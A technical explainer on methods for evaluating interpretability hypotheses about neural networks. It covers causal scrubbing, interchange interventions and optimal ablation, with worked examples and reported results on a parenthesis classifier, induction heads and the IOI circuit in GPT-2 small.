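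Chan and colleagues give an example in which even marginal realism affects the result. A network has three modules and normally relies on the first two. It was trained with dropout, which randomly switches modules off, so it has learned to use the third module whenever the second is missing. Setting the second module's activation to zero triggers this backup and makes the second module look unimportant. Resampling the activation doesn't trigger the backup, so performance falls, which Chan and colleagues regard as the more accurate result. However, part of the fall could be spoofing under Li and Janson's distinction.

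The guarantee is weaker for important activations. The algorithm computes each one from its parents' current activations, which may come from different inputs. In the four-input network, suppose the reference has $s = 0$, and the algorithm draws input 1 for $A$ and input 2 for $B$. Then $A$ and $B$ are both 1, a value each takes on some ordinary input. But $C$ becomes 2, and on ordinary inputs it is always 0 or 10. Over the eight possible pairs, $C$ takes the values 0, 2, −2, 0, 10, 12, 8 and 10, so half of all scrubbed runs give it a value that no input produces. Lemma 1 still holds, because every interpreted value is correct.

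These unnatural values don't change the answers here, since 8 and 12 still give "yes" and −2 and 2 still give "no". Now suppose the network also contains a hidden pathway that forces the answer "yes" whenever $C$ is between 1 and 3. No ordinary input activates it, so the hypothesis still describes every ordinary run correctly, but the scrubbed network gets one run in eight wrong.

A researcher could repair this by making the hypothesis more detailed. On ordinary inputs, $A$ and $B$ contain deviations of +1 and −1 that cancel. If the hypothesis includes the deviation in what each component represents, the two draws must match on it, and $C$ returns to 0 or 10. But every input in this dataset has a different combination of feature and deviation, so the algorithm can only draw the original input again, which makes the activations perfectly realistic but also means the test can't fail.

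### How the mixture grows with detail

A more detailed hypothesis about what happens inside a component requires more mixing there. For example, Chan and colleagues tested several increasingly detailed hypotheses on a parenthesis classifier. In the simplest, three attention heads pass important information directly to the final classification. In the test of this hypothesis, each head's output comes from a separate sequence, and a fourth sequence supplies all the other terms. Each head still processes an ordinary sequence from beginning to end, so its output is marginally realistic, and only the sum of the terms is a mixture.

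Under a more specific hypothesis, two of those heads depend on the proportion of parentheses that are open, which an earlier head computes, and on whether the first parenthesis is open. For each head, the algorithm takes these two pieces of information from different sequences, and it takes the unimportant inputs from other sequences. Each run now combines ten sequences, and the output of each of the two heads depends on several of them.

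The most detailed hypothesis, with 51 inputs, also divides up the third head's input. This head checks each position for a sign of incorrectly nested parentheses, and a single sign makes it classify the sequence as unbalanced. The hypothesis describes the information at each position separately, so the algorithm draws a different sequence for each one. Each drawn sequence must match the reference on whether the nesting test passes at that position.

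Some sequences pass the test at a given position but still carry a sign of imbalance there, because the network doesn't compute exactly the feature in the hypothesis. A balanced sequence normally contains no such sign, but a mixture of up to 40 sequences easily can. If each of 40 draws had a 5% chance of carrying a misleading sign, the chance that at least one did would be $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or about 87%. When Chan and colleagues tested this part of the hypothesis without the extra detail about the other two heads, the average loss on balanced sequences was 3.61, compared with an overall loss of 0.0003 for the intact network. The loss fell when they replaced the nesting test with one closer to the network's own computation.

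They also restricted the mixture by hand. A sequence could supply the activation at a position only if it was long enough to have a parenthesis there. Otherwise the head might have received several end-of-sequence markers at once, an off-distribution case they didn't want to make claims about. This restriction mainly keeps the combined state plausible, while a second one accounts for something the network turned out to encode. They had discovered that the activation at the marker's own position contains information about the last parenthesis, so they allowed swaps there only between sequences that ended with the same one.

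### Sampling together or separately

By default, the unimportant parents of a node share one random input. Researchers can instead use one random input for the entire network, or a separate one for every unimportant activation.

In the cancelling pair from Grant and colleagues, two components contribute $h_1 - h_2$ to the score and are equal on every ordinary input, so the hypothesis that both are unimportant is correct. If the algorithm takes both from the same random input, they still cancel and the score doesn't change, but if it takes them from different inputs, they may not cancel, and the network's answer can change. The algorithm uses the same input by default here, but only because the two components feed the same node and are both unimportant under the hypothesis. If $h_1$ had a meaning under the hypothesis and only $h_2$ were unimportant, the algorithm would draw them from different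 inputs.

By default, causal scrubbing keeps unimportant activations correlated if they feed the same node. Chan and colleagues chose this over sampling everything separately partly because they want the inputs to the treeified network to be "somewhat reasonable", with some of the correlations found in the training distribution. They aren't sure which correlations matter, and they give no criterion for how much joint realism is enough. The correlations that the default keeps may not match the ones the network relies on.

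More separate sampling doesn't always lower the score. In the parenthesis classifier, the third head's input at each position is a sum of five terms: the token's embedding (the vector that initially represents it) and the outputs of two attention layers and two MLPs. Chan and colleagues varied how many sequences supplied these terms at each position:

| Source of the five terms at each position | Loss recovered |
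|---|---|
| All five from one sequence | 77% |
| First attention layer and both MLPs from one sequence, the rest from a random one | 81% |
| First attention layer and each MLP from three separate sequences, the rest from a random one | 84% |

The score rose from one row to the next even though the activations became less realistic. When all five terms come from one sequence, together they can carry a misleading sign of imbalance. Drawing them from several sequences can dilute that sign until the head no longer responds to it. Chan and colleagues don't consider the higher scores legitimate, because a hypothesis that allows separate draws also allows the terms to come from one sequence.

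The causal scrubbing experiments on the two-layer language model paired each text with one other text and took all the unimportant activations from that second text. Because the hypotheses specified only which paths mattered, each run mixed only two texts. The experiments used the same pairs for every hypothesis, which made the comparisons less noisy.

### Limits set by the dataset

The amount of mixing also depends on the dataset's inputs. If $m$ equally likely inputs share a feature value, the algorithm redraws the original input with probability $1/m$. A small $m$ therefore keeps activations realistic but makes the test easier, and there is no test when $m = 1$. Redwood Research points out that this problem disappears if researchers can generate new inputs with the required feature. This is easy for IOI, where anyone can write more sentences in which Mary is the giver, but much harder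 for rare combinations of features in ordinary web text.

Requiring inputs to agree exactly on a feature's value does little to keep activations natural, because two inputs can have the same feature value and very different activations. Redwood Research see an inconsistency in their method requiring this exact agreement when, in practice, they accept hypotheses that only approximately preserve the network's performance.

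If two features coincide on every input in the dataset, they define the same equivalence classes, and causal scrubbing can't show which one the network uses. A researcher would need inputs from outside the dataset to separate them, and would then be testing the network on a different distribution. Strong correlation causes a milder version of this problem. Chan and colleagues first hypothesised that two heads in the parenthesis classifier check for equal numbers of open and closed parentheses. They then found that the heads also check whether the first parenthesis is open, which matters for sequences such as `)(()`. The first hypothesis had scored reasonably high, so the score alone wouldn't have shown them that anything was missing.

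### Comparison with interchange interventions

The theory of causal abstraction offers another way to test an interpretation. It defines when a simple causal model accurately summarizes a more detailed one, such as a neural network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces its use on neural networks to work by Geiger and others, which built on 2019 proposals by Beckers and Halpern. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the general theory and includes causal scrubbing among the methods it covers.

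The basic tool is the interchange intervention. A researcher performs it on both the network and the interpretation, then compares their outputs. The proportion of outputs that match, called interchange intervention accuracy, measures how well the interpretation fits the network.

An interchange intervention can distinguish hypotheses that causal scrubbing can't, because it can change an activation's meaning. In the four-input network, suppose one interpretation is that $C$ represents "$A$ and $B$ are both 1" and another is that it represents "$A$ or $B$ is 1", where $A$ and $B$ stand for their interpreted values. These values always agree on ordinary inputs, so the interpretations are equivalent there. By Lemma 1, the values also always agree in scrubbed runs, so causal scrubbing gives both interpretations the same score.

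An interchange intervention can distinguish the two interpretations. We run the network on input 1 but replace $A$'s activation with its activation from input 3. $A$ then represents 1 and $B$ represents 0, so the first interpretation predicts "no" and the second predicts "yes". The network computes $C = 6 - 1 = 5$ and outputs "no", which supports the first interpretation.

But $C$ never equals 5 on an ordinary input. Any threshold from 0 up to just below 10 would give the same answers on ordinary data, so the data didn't determine how the network should treat a 5. If the threshold were 2, the same intervention would support the second interpretation. Either result is true of the network as a mathematical function, but the difference never affects its ordinary behaviour. Redwood Research have a similar concern that tests meant to change the output could push the network so far off distribution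 that a correct explanation of its ordinary behaviour would fail.

Interchange interventions don't treeify the network, so every later component that uses an activation receives the same value, which causal scrubbing may not preserve. They still don't make the altered component consistent with others that the researcher left alone. Geiger and colleagues also define recursive interchange interventions, in which one replacement can depend on the results of earlier ones.

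Causal scrubbing keeps the interpreted values in ordinary combinations but can send conflicting copies of one component to different places. Interchange interventions keep those copies consistent but can create combinations of interpreted values that never occur. Neither method is therefore more realistic in every respect. Neither is always stricter, either. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, compared both with a third approach and found that each of the three accepts some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects.

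### When resampling is harmless

Mixing inputs is harmless if later computation doesn't use any correlation that the mixing removes. The hypothesis therefore has to include every correlation that matters to later computation, even those that only keep activations within a range the network can handle. In the original four-input network, the answer depends only on whether $C$ is above 7, and agreement on $s$ is enough to preserve that. With the hidden pathway added, the answer also depends on whether the deviations in $A$ and $B$ cancel, so the hypothesis has to include those deviations too.

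Researchers can't confirm this condition in advance, because they would already need to know how the network works. The test is therefore most realistic when the hypothesis is already complete. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) found that the method accurately identifies true hypotheses on synthetic graphs whose correct description they knew. That is encouraging, but a trained network may respond to unnatural activations in ways that nobody designed and that no description of its ordinary behaviour would include.

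A low score indicates that the hypothesis left out something that affects the scrubbed network, but not how much the omitted detail matters on ordinary inputs. In the network with the hidden pathway, scrubbing makes one answer in eight wrong because the hypothesis omits the deviations in $A$ and $B$. On ordinary inputs, those deviations always cancel and never affect an answer.

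## What causal scrubbing's scores have shown, and when they mislead

When Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022, it tried the method on two small transformers, the parenthesis classifier from the earlier examples and a language model that continues repeated text. Neither explanation it tested recovered all of the loss, and at least one of the researchers later admitted not knowing what the percentages of recovered loss meant.

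### The parenthesis classifier

The classifier has three layers with two attention heads each. It reads up to 40 parentheses and outputs the probability that they are balanced. Chan and colleagues tested it on randomly generated sequences, of which 26% are balanced. The intact model classifies 99.99% of the sequences correctly, with an average loss of 0.0003. Shuffling the labels raises the loss to 4.30, which corresponds to 0% loss recovered.

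A sequence is balanced if it has as many open parentheses as closed ones and if, reading from right to left, the open ones never outnumber the closed ones. The increasingly detailed hypotheses that Chan and colleagues tested combine three claims:

- **Claim 1:** Two heads report the counting test and the first-parenthesis check, and a third reports the nesting test.
- **Claim 2:** The two counting heads depend on an earlier head, which measures the proportion of open parentheses, and on the first parenthesis.
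- **Claim 3:** The nesting head combines separate checks at every position.

| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

Redwood Research describe the claims as reasonably but not completely accurate. However, these percentages are a poor guide to accuracy on their own. In a later comment, one of the authors acknowledged that the full hypothesis leaves the classifier with a loss of 1.22, which is worse than that of a model that ignores its input. Such a model would do best by giving every sequence a 26% chance of being balanced, for a loss of

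$$-0.26\log 0.26 - 0.74\log 0.74 \approx 0.57.$$

On the loss recovered scale, this constant guess scores $(0.57 - 4.30)/(0.0003 - 4.30)$, or about 87%. Claims 1 and 2 together score only slightly higher, and both hypotheses that include claim 3 score lower.

The comment's author still considered the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed classifier remains very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss, and rescaling its outputs would probably give a lower loss than a constant guess. Its accuracy partly supports this. In a test of claims 1 and 2, it classified 87% of sequences correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

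Large errors in a hypothesis can also make only a small difference to the score. When Chan and colleagues left the first-parenthesis check out of claim 1, the score was still 88%. Adding the check raised the score to 93% and halved the average loss on balanced sequences, from 1.31 to 0.65. In the test of claims 1 and 2, they also replaced the output of the head that measures the proportion of open parentheses with its output on a random sequence. The score fell only from 88% to 84%, even though that head is central to claim 2.

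### Induction in a two-layer language model

Language models often predict that a sequence from earlier in a text will repeat, which researchers call induction. If a text contains "Dursley", which the model splits into " D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", the model predicts "ley". In the simplest account, a previous-token head in the first layer adds information to each token about the one before it. An induction head in the second layer then attends to the token that followed the earlier "urs", which is "ley", and copies it.

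The Redwood team's *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on a language model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The texts came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The researchers kept only those ending in tokens after which induction is often useful, but they didn't check whether it was useful in each text.

Under the simple hypothesis, the two induction heads compute their queries and values directly from the token embeddings, and their keys from the previous-token head's reading of the preceding token. The researchers tested each part separately and then all three together. They gradually revised the hypothesis as follows:

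| What the hypothesis allows | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds what all first-layer heads read from the current or previous token, ignoring how their attention varies | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
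| Replaces three of those heads with a simpler description in the queries, and returns to the three-token rule for the keys | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds a rough rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The 35% score is for a deliberately simple version of induction. Earlier work had already suggested that induction heads can match several tokens at once, and some of the researchers who wrote the original paper on induction heads guessed roughly the right figure when the team described the experiment to them.

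These percentages use a different scale from those for the parenthesis classifier. The intact model has a loss of 0.160 on this dataset, and replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on another text raises it to 0.213. In the write-up, this difference of 0.053 counts as 100%, so a score of 0% means that the induction heads contribute nothing while the rest of the model still works. If the baseline had been shuffled labels, with a loss of 1, for example, the simple account would have scored about 96% instead of 35%, and even the model with no useful output from its induction heads would have scored 94%.

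### Why detail lowers the score

Redwood Research expects more specific hypotheses to score lower because they permit more swaps, often at several successive layers. If a hypothesis gets a feature slightly wrong, each extra swap may change information that later layers use.

The errors also compound. For induction, the score for all three parts together is always close to the product of their separate scores. In the simple account, $0.51 \times 0.79 \times 0.90$ is about 36%, and the measured score is 35%. By the same rule, three parts that each recover 97% would recover about 91% together. In the parenthesis classifier, adding claim 2 to claim 1 lowers the score by 5 percentage points, and adding claim 3 instead lowers it by 9. If these losses added up, the full hypothesis would recover 79%, but it recovers 72%.

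A better explanation can get a lower score. One hypothesis about induction scored 91%, but it left four heads intact without explaining what they do. The researchers preferred a hypothesis that described three of these heads more precisely, at least for the queries, even though it scored only 86%.

### What a middling score means

A middling score could mean that the hypothesis omits a mechanism the network normally uses, or that the swaps broke a correlation and put the network in a state it does not normally encounter. Both probably happened in the induction experiments.

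The simple account left out a real mechanism, matching on three tokens, and including it raised the score from 62% to 76%. The next improvement is harder to interpret. Some first-layer heads attend almost entirely to copies of the current token, anywhere in the text. Every copy has the same embedding, so each head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current token.

In the earlier tests, however, the head's attention pattern came from a different text, with the copies in other places. Such a pattern might give matching tokens only 0.3 of the attention, with the rest going to unrelated ones. This dilutes the head's output even if induction doesn't depend on where the copies are.

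To avoid this, the researchers estimated what three such heads would output if they attended only to the current token. They kept this estimate and resampled only the rest of each head's output. The queries then recovered 97%, compared with 98% when the heads were left intact. Much of the earlier shortfall in the queries therefore seems to have come from diluted outputs, and relatively little from information in the heads' varying attention patterns.

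The parenthesis classifier probably has both problems too. Mixed sequences give the nesting head misleading signs of imbalance, and Chan and colleagues have some evidence that the hypothesis omits a pathway. A head that the hypothesis treats as unimportant seems to detect certain nesting errors and pass that information to one of the counting heads. This would explain why that counting head often correctly rejected sequences that failed only the nesting test, even though it doesn't check nesting under the hypothesis.

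The score alone can't separate these causes. Researchers have to change the hypothesis or the sampling, see which inputs improve, and work out why.

### The researchers' later doubts

A few months after publication, one of the researchers commented under the Redwood Research post that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores, adding, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The researcher gave "numbers like 20% and 50%" for the induction and parenthesis explanations, respectively, without showing a calculation. Each is below the post's lowest score for that explanation, which is 35% for induction and 72% for parentheses.

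The commenter would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct. At the scores they had obtained, they preferred to call the explanations partially correct, which raised the question of how to measure partial correctness. They proposed using causal scrubbing scores to search for explanations, then judging each explanation by whether it helps with another task, such as constructing inputs on which the network fails.

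In a later review on the same page, Buck Shlegeris still called the score the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for, but he considered the work's main results negative. He had come to believe that interpretability research wouldn't produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy examples, so measuring faithfulness no longer seemed important to him. Redwood ended its interpretability work a few months after the experiments, and he was glad that causal scrubbing had helped persuade the team to stop.

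Shlegeris thought few people had built on causal scrubbing because it is annoying to implement, makes explanations look bad, and addresses a question that most interpretability researchers weren't focusing on. Someone who replied largely agreed but listed some uses on small models. They had written their own version and used it to check published explanations of networks that perform modular arithmetic, and the explanations held up quite well. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two interpretability challenges.

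### Tests on larger circuits

Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the paper that proposed a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, later applied causal scrubbing to that circuit. He measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one, before the scores are converted to probabilities. In the original paper, the circuit kept 87% of this difference when he and his co-authors replaced everything outside it with mean activations.

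For causal scrubbing, Variengien replaced the activations outside the circuit with activations from a prompt that had the same template but random names. He first specified which attention heads mattered and how they were connected, and let every path pass freely through the MLPs. This preserved 50% of the logit difference. When he also restricted the paths through the MLPs, only 22% remained. The results varied between prompts, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. With 100 prompts, the standard errors are about 6 points, so noise doesn't explain the gap between 50% and 22%.

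Variengien gives two reasons why his first result was so much lower than 87%. Resampling does more damage than mean ablation in this case, and causal scrubbing tests individual paths, whereas the original test kept or replaced whole nodes. In the original test, a head late in the circuit could receive an earlier head's intact output along routes that weren't part of the explanation, and causal scrubbing blocks those routes.

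He was as unsure as the Redwood commenter about what to conclude from the numbers. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths, which nobody can yet describe succinctly, also matter. The result made him less confident in the explanation, but he didn't think it seriously undermined the paper.

Some researchers have tried to train networks that are easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 non-zero in the sparsest models. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, replacing every deleted node with its average activation over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller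 than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. One circuit, which decides whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Gao and colleagues found that keeping only a circuit preserved performance, while removing only that circuit severely reduced it. The circuits are therefore sufficient and necessary under mean ablation, but these tests don't check whether each node represents what they think it does. They acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect measure and that full confidence in the circuits will require some variant of causal scrubbing.

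They did test one explanation roughly as the Redwood commenter had recommended. In a circuit that closes nested lists, a head appears to measure nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all preceding tokens. If so, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should have the opposite effect. Both predictions were correct, even for the complete model. Unlike a percentage, this test shows that the explanation lets researchers predict particular errors.

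### How a wrong hypothesis can score well

The loss usually rises when a hypothesis leaves out something the network uses. But an incorrect hypothesis can lower the loss by breaking a correlation that normally hurts performance, or by adding information the network doesn't have.

Chan and colleagues illustrate added information with a game. The network receives a number and a setting, which is EASY or HARD with equal probability. It has to guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the network can't calculate. The scores are as follows:

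| Setting | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

Guessing gives an average score of 0.5 on EASY and −5 on HARD. The network therefore guesses on EASY and outputs "I don't know" on HARD, which gives it an overall average of 0.25.

Now suppose the hypothesis is that the network gives its usual guess on EASY inputs but the correct answer on HARD ones. Causal scrubbing may replace the network's output with its output on any input that has the same answer under the hypothesis. Half of these substitutes are EASY and half are HARD, whatever the setting of the original input:

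| Original setting | Substitute's setting | Output of the network | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | EASY | The original guess | 0.5 |
| EASY | HARD | "I don't know" | 0 |
| HARD | EASY | The correct answer | 10 |
| HARD | HARD | "I don't know" | 0 |

For example, if a HARD input's correct answer is 1, the network must predict 1 on any EASY input that replaces it. The person running the test has used the correct answer to choose the substitute, so the network appears able to compute that answer. The average score rises to $(0.5 + 0 + 10 + 0)/4 = 2.625$, more than ten times the intact network's score.

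With randomly shuffled outputs, the average score is −1.125, so the false hypothesis recovers about 273% of the intact network's performance. Such a large improvement would make most researchers suspicious, but a smaller one could offset the harm from a missing mechanism and produce a convincing score near 100%.

Separate sampling can produce this kind of improvement without using the correct answer. Suppose a network's output contains a noise term $\varepsilon$ that is independent of everything else and equally likely to be +2 or −2. It adds the variance of $\varepsilon$, which is 4, to the average squared error. If we rewrite the network so that two nodes each contribute $\varepsilon/2$, the halves are equal on every ordinary input. Under a hypothesis that lets us resample them from different inputs, the variance becomes

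$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right) + \mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{\varepsilon'}{2}\right) = 1 + 1 = 2,$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the noise on the other input. The two halves now cancel half the time, so the network looks more accurate than it is. A hypothesis could also omit a mechanism that reduces the error by 2 and still match the intact network's loss.

Noise like this can occur when a network uses one neuron for several features, because one feature's activity then interferes with the network's estimate of another. Redwood Research also cites the parenthesis classifier's higher scores under separate sampling as a practical example of the variance problem.

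A hypothesis can also look better than it should if it leaves out a component that hurts performance on the chosen inputs. The IOI circuit contains negative name mover heads, which reduce the model's preference for the correct name. These heads may be useful in other texts, where copying a name would be a mistake, but they only lower performance on a dataset where copying always works.

For example, suppose a copying mechanism adds 5 to the correct name's margin, inhibitory heads subtract 2, and some unknown component adds 2. The intact network's margin is 5. If the hypothesis includes only the copying mechanism, and the resampled contributions of the other parts average zero, the margin is still 5, so the hypothesis appears complete even though it leaves out the inhibition and the unknown component.

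Errors can also cancel across inputs, because the score compares average losses. One reader of the Redwood posts gave the example of a network that computes $\sin(x)$, tested on data where the correct answer is always zero. If scrubbing changed the output to $\cos(x)$, the average squared error over a full cycle would stay at one half, even though most outputs would change. Chan and colleagues considered comparing the full distributions of losses but preferred averages, because matching the distributions well would require explaining the network's random noise.

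### An adversary who adds detail

These examples led Chan and colleagues to stop hoping that causal scrubbing could verify explanations the way a computer program verifies mathematical proofs. They suspect that no efficient test could reject every false explanation. In their view, evidence for an interpretation is always provisional, because someone may point out another fact that changes the conclusion.

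Their proposed remedy is to let an adversary look for such facts. The adversary adds details to a hypothesis, which restricts the swaps, and tries to change the score as much as possible. If the score changes considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. This applies to all three of the examples with numbers above:

- In the guessing game, the adversary adds the EASY or HARD setting to the output's interpretation. HARD inputs can then replace only HARD inputs, and the average score returns from 2.625 to 0.25.
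- In the noise example, the adversary requires both halves to come from the same input, which restores the variance to 4.
- In the copying example, the adversary includes the inhibitory heads. The margin falls from 5 to 3, so the hypothesis no longer accounts for the whole behaviour.

The adversary exposes omissions but doesn't necessarily correct false labels. In the guessing game, the expanded hypothesis still includes the false claim that the network answers correctly on HARD inputs, yet its score now exactly matches the intact network's. Causal scrubbing can't detect the error because every permitted substitute for a HARD input also produces "I don't know".

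To run this test, researchers must combine two hypotheses into one that permits a swap only if both permit it. This is simple when they use the same computational graph. Each node's new interpretation is the pair of its two original interpretations, so a substitute input has to match on both.

The difficulty is that the graph can be rewritten, and the adversary may need a different graph that computes the same function. For instance, a layer's output might be an estimate plus a residual in one hypothesis's graph and a product of two factors in the adversary's. Swapping the residual may then have no counterpart in the adversary's graph, and there may be no way to join the graphs.

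Forbidding rewrites would avoid this problem, but researchers need them to test claims about continuous features or about parts of an activation. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies formal explanations of neural networks, had worked on essentially the same problem for some time. When Chan and colleagues proposed the adversarial test, neither group had a solution.

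## How optimal ablation chooses its constant

Optimal ablation measures how much a network depends on a component, so unlike causal scrubbing, it doesn't need an explanation of what the network computes to test. Li and Janson ask what the best the network could have done on a task without the component is. To answer this, they replace the component's activation with the single constant that reduces performance the least, and take that reduction as the component's importance.

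### The question and its four parts

We can turn the question into a measurement once we decide what counts as performance, what we may change in the network, what it means for the network to lack the component, and why we want the best result.

Li and Janson measure performance as the expected loss over a distribution of task inputs, comparing the ablated network's output with the full network's output rather than with the correct answers. For language models, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two outputs. The full network has a loss of zero, so no ablated network can have a lower loss. If the loss were measured against the correct answers, removing a component that hurts performance on the task, such as a negative name mover head, could make the ablated network score better than the full network.

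The full network's output is also more informative than a label because it gives a probability for every possible token, whereas a text contains only one next token at each point. Researchers therefore need fewer prompts to estimate the loss. The disadvantage is that the network's quirks count as performance. Suppose a network computes a good answer and then adds noise that changes its predictions without making them worse on average. The part that adds the noise matters by Li and Janson's standard, but wouldn't if we compared outputs with correct answers.

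We are studying one particular network, so we may change only the component's activation. Training the network with dropout would make zero a neutral replacement, because later layers would learn to treat it as a sign that a component is missing, but we would then be studying a different network. Li and Janson also expect dropout to spread the same computation over many components, which would make it harder to find out what each one does.

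Removing a component completely requires a replacement that doesn't depend on the current input. Optimal ablation meets this requirement, so it is a total ablation. Some other learned replacements don't. For example, Li and Janson discuss a method from De Cao and colleagues (2021) that replaces masked words with a vector learned separately for each input, so the vector can contain information about the words it replaces.

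Optimal ablation uses the constant that harms the network's performance least. All total ablations remove the same information, so any extra damage comes from spoofing. The damage done by the least harmful constant is therefore the closest measure of what the network loses without that information.

### The definition and the proof

Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the constant $a$ replaces the activation of component $A$ on every input:

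$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\bigl[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))\bigr].$$

Here $L$ is the loss between two outputs. The optimal constant is the one that minimizes this average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \, g(a).$$

The intact network's loss is zero, so the ablation loss gap is simply $g(a^*)$. Li and Janson prove that no total ablation has a smaller gap. Let $R$ be the replacement that some other total ablation uses, which may be random but must be independent of the input $X$. The proof has four steps:

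1. The gap of this ablation is its average loss over both the input and the replacement, $\mathbb{E}_{X,R}[L(M_A(X, R), M(X))]$.
2. We can compute this average in two stages, first over the inputs for each value of $R$ and then over the values of $R$. This gives $\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[\mathbb{E}_X[L(M_A(X, R), M(X)) \mid R]\bigr]$.
3. Since $R$ is independent of $X$, fixing $R = a$ doesn't change the distribution of inputs. The inner average is therefore $g(a)$, and the gap is $\mathbb{E}_R[g(R)]$.
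4. By definition, $g(R)$ is never below $g(a^*)$, so its average can't be either.

A random replacement is thus no better than a lottery over constants, and a lottery can't beat its best prize.

For example, suppose a component's activation is 0 on half of all inputs and 2 on the other half. The rest of the network squares it, so the output is 0 or 4. If the loss is squared error, then

$$g(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[a^4 + (a^2 - 4)^2\bigr].$$

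| Replacement | Output | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 8 |
| Resampled: 0 or 2 | 0 or 4 | 8 |
| Mean: 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Optimal: $\sqrt{2}$ | 2 | 4 |

The optimal constant makes the network output 2, the midpoint of the two ordinary outputs. This is also the best guess for anyone who doesn't know which input the network received.

### What the proof leaves open

The constant $-\sqrt{2}$ does just as well in this example. Li and Janson call their method the unique answer to the question they started with. The minimum loss is unique, but several constants may achieve it, so two researchers could agree on a component's importance while inserting very different activations.

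The third step of the proof fails if the replacement depends on the input, so the result doesn't cover partial ablations. An extreme partial ablation leaves the activation unchanged, so its gap is zero. Counterfactual ablation can have a smaller or larger gap than optimal ablation, because it retains some information about the input but may also insert misleading information.

The guarantee also applies to only one task distribution and one loss. A constant that is optimal for IOI prompts may be a poor choice for other text, and one that minimizes KL divergence may not be best by another measure. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that the manual IOI circuit retained about 96% of GPT-2 small's logit difference with mean activations, but 91% with constants trained to minimize KL divergence, although the two percentages use different empty-circuit baselines.

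An average loss can also hide poor performance on rare inputs. With the trained constants, the circuit chose the same name as GPT-2 small on nearly every prompt that the model answered correctly, but on only 10% of those it got wrong. With means, the circuit reproduced 15% of the errors. These errors barely affect the average because the model made only 225 of them on one test set of 26,000 prompts.

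Rarity is probably not the whole explanation. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in a circuit search, the circuits found under mean ablation reproduced 37% of errors, up from 9%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 99% to 91%.

### Why the excess counts as spoofing

Li and Janson attribute any loss above the optimal gap to spoofing, because a total ablation with a larger gap removes no more information than the optimal constant does. In the squaring example, spoofing therefore accounts for 1 of the 5 units of loss under mean ablation and 4 of the 8 under resampling.

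The inference assumes that the optimal constant doesn't help the network in some new way, for example by activating a mechanism it doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely for complex tasks.

Even the optimal constant may cause some spoofing. In the squaring example, the network can produce a sensible compromise because an activation between 0 and 2 gives an output between 0 and 4. Suppose instead that the rest of the network outputs 0 when the activation is below 1 and 4 otherwise. It behaves as before on ordinary inputs, but it turns every constant into one of the two possible answers. Every constant therefore gives an average loss of 8, whereas an output of 2 would give 4. Li and Janson explain more generally that if a component normally conveys strong, exact information, there may be no value that hedges between inputs. The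 minimum gap can therefore still overstate the effect of deletion.

### When the optimal constant is the mean

In one special case, optimal ablation is the same as mean ablation. Suppose later computation is linear in the activation, so that

$$M_A(X, a) = W(X)\,a + b(X),$$

where the matrix $W(X)$ and the vector $b(X)$ may depend on the input. Suppose also that the loss is squared error and that $W(X)$ is independent of $A(X)$. The error from inserting $a$ is then $W(X)(a - A(X))$, because $b(X)$ cancels.

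If $\mu$ is the mean activation and $S = \mathbb{E}[W(X)^\top W(X)]$, the expected loss separates into two terms:

$$g(a) = (a - \mu)^\top S\,(a - \mu) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(A(X) - \mu)^\top S\,(A(X) - \mu)\bigr].$$

Only the first term depends on the constant $a$. It is never negative and is zero at $a = \mu$, so the mean is optimal.

Independence matters because a network may rely on a component more on some inputs than on others. A later attention head, for instance, might read a component's output strongly on one prompt and almost ignore it on another. Suppose the activation is 0 when its weight is 3, and 10 when its weight is 1, with the two cases equally common. Squared error multiplies each squared deviation by the square of the weight, so the best constant is

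$$\frac{9 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 10}{9 + 1} = 1,$$

whereas the mean is 5. The average loss is 45 at the optimum and 125 at the mean.

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, derives a similar formula for approximating the best constant when later computation is nonlinear. For a single unit with activation $a_s$ on sample $s$, it is

$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s a_s - \sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s},$$

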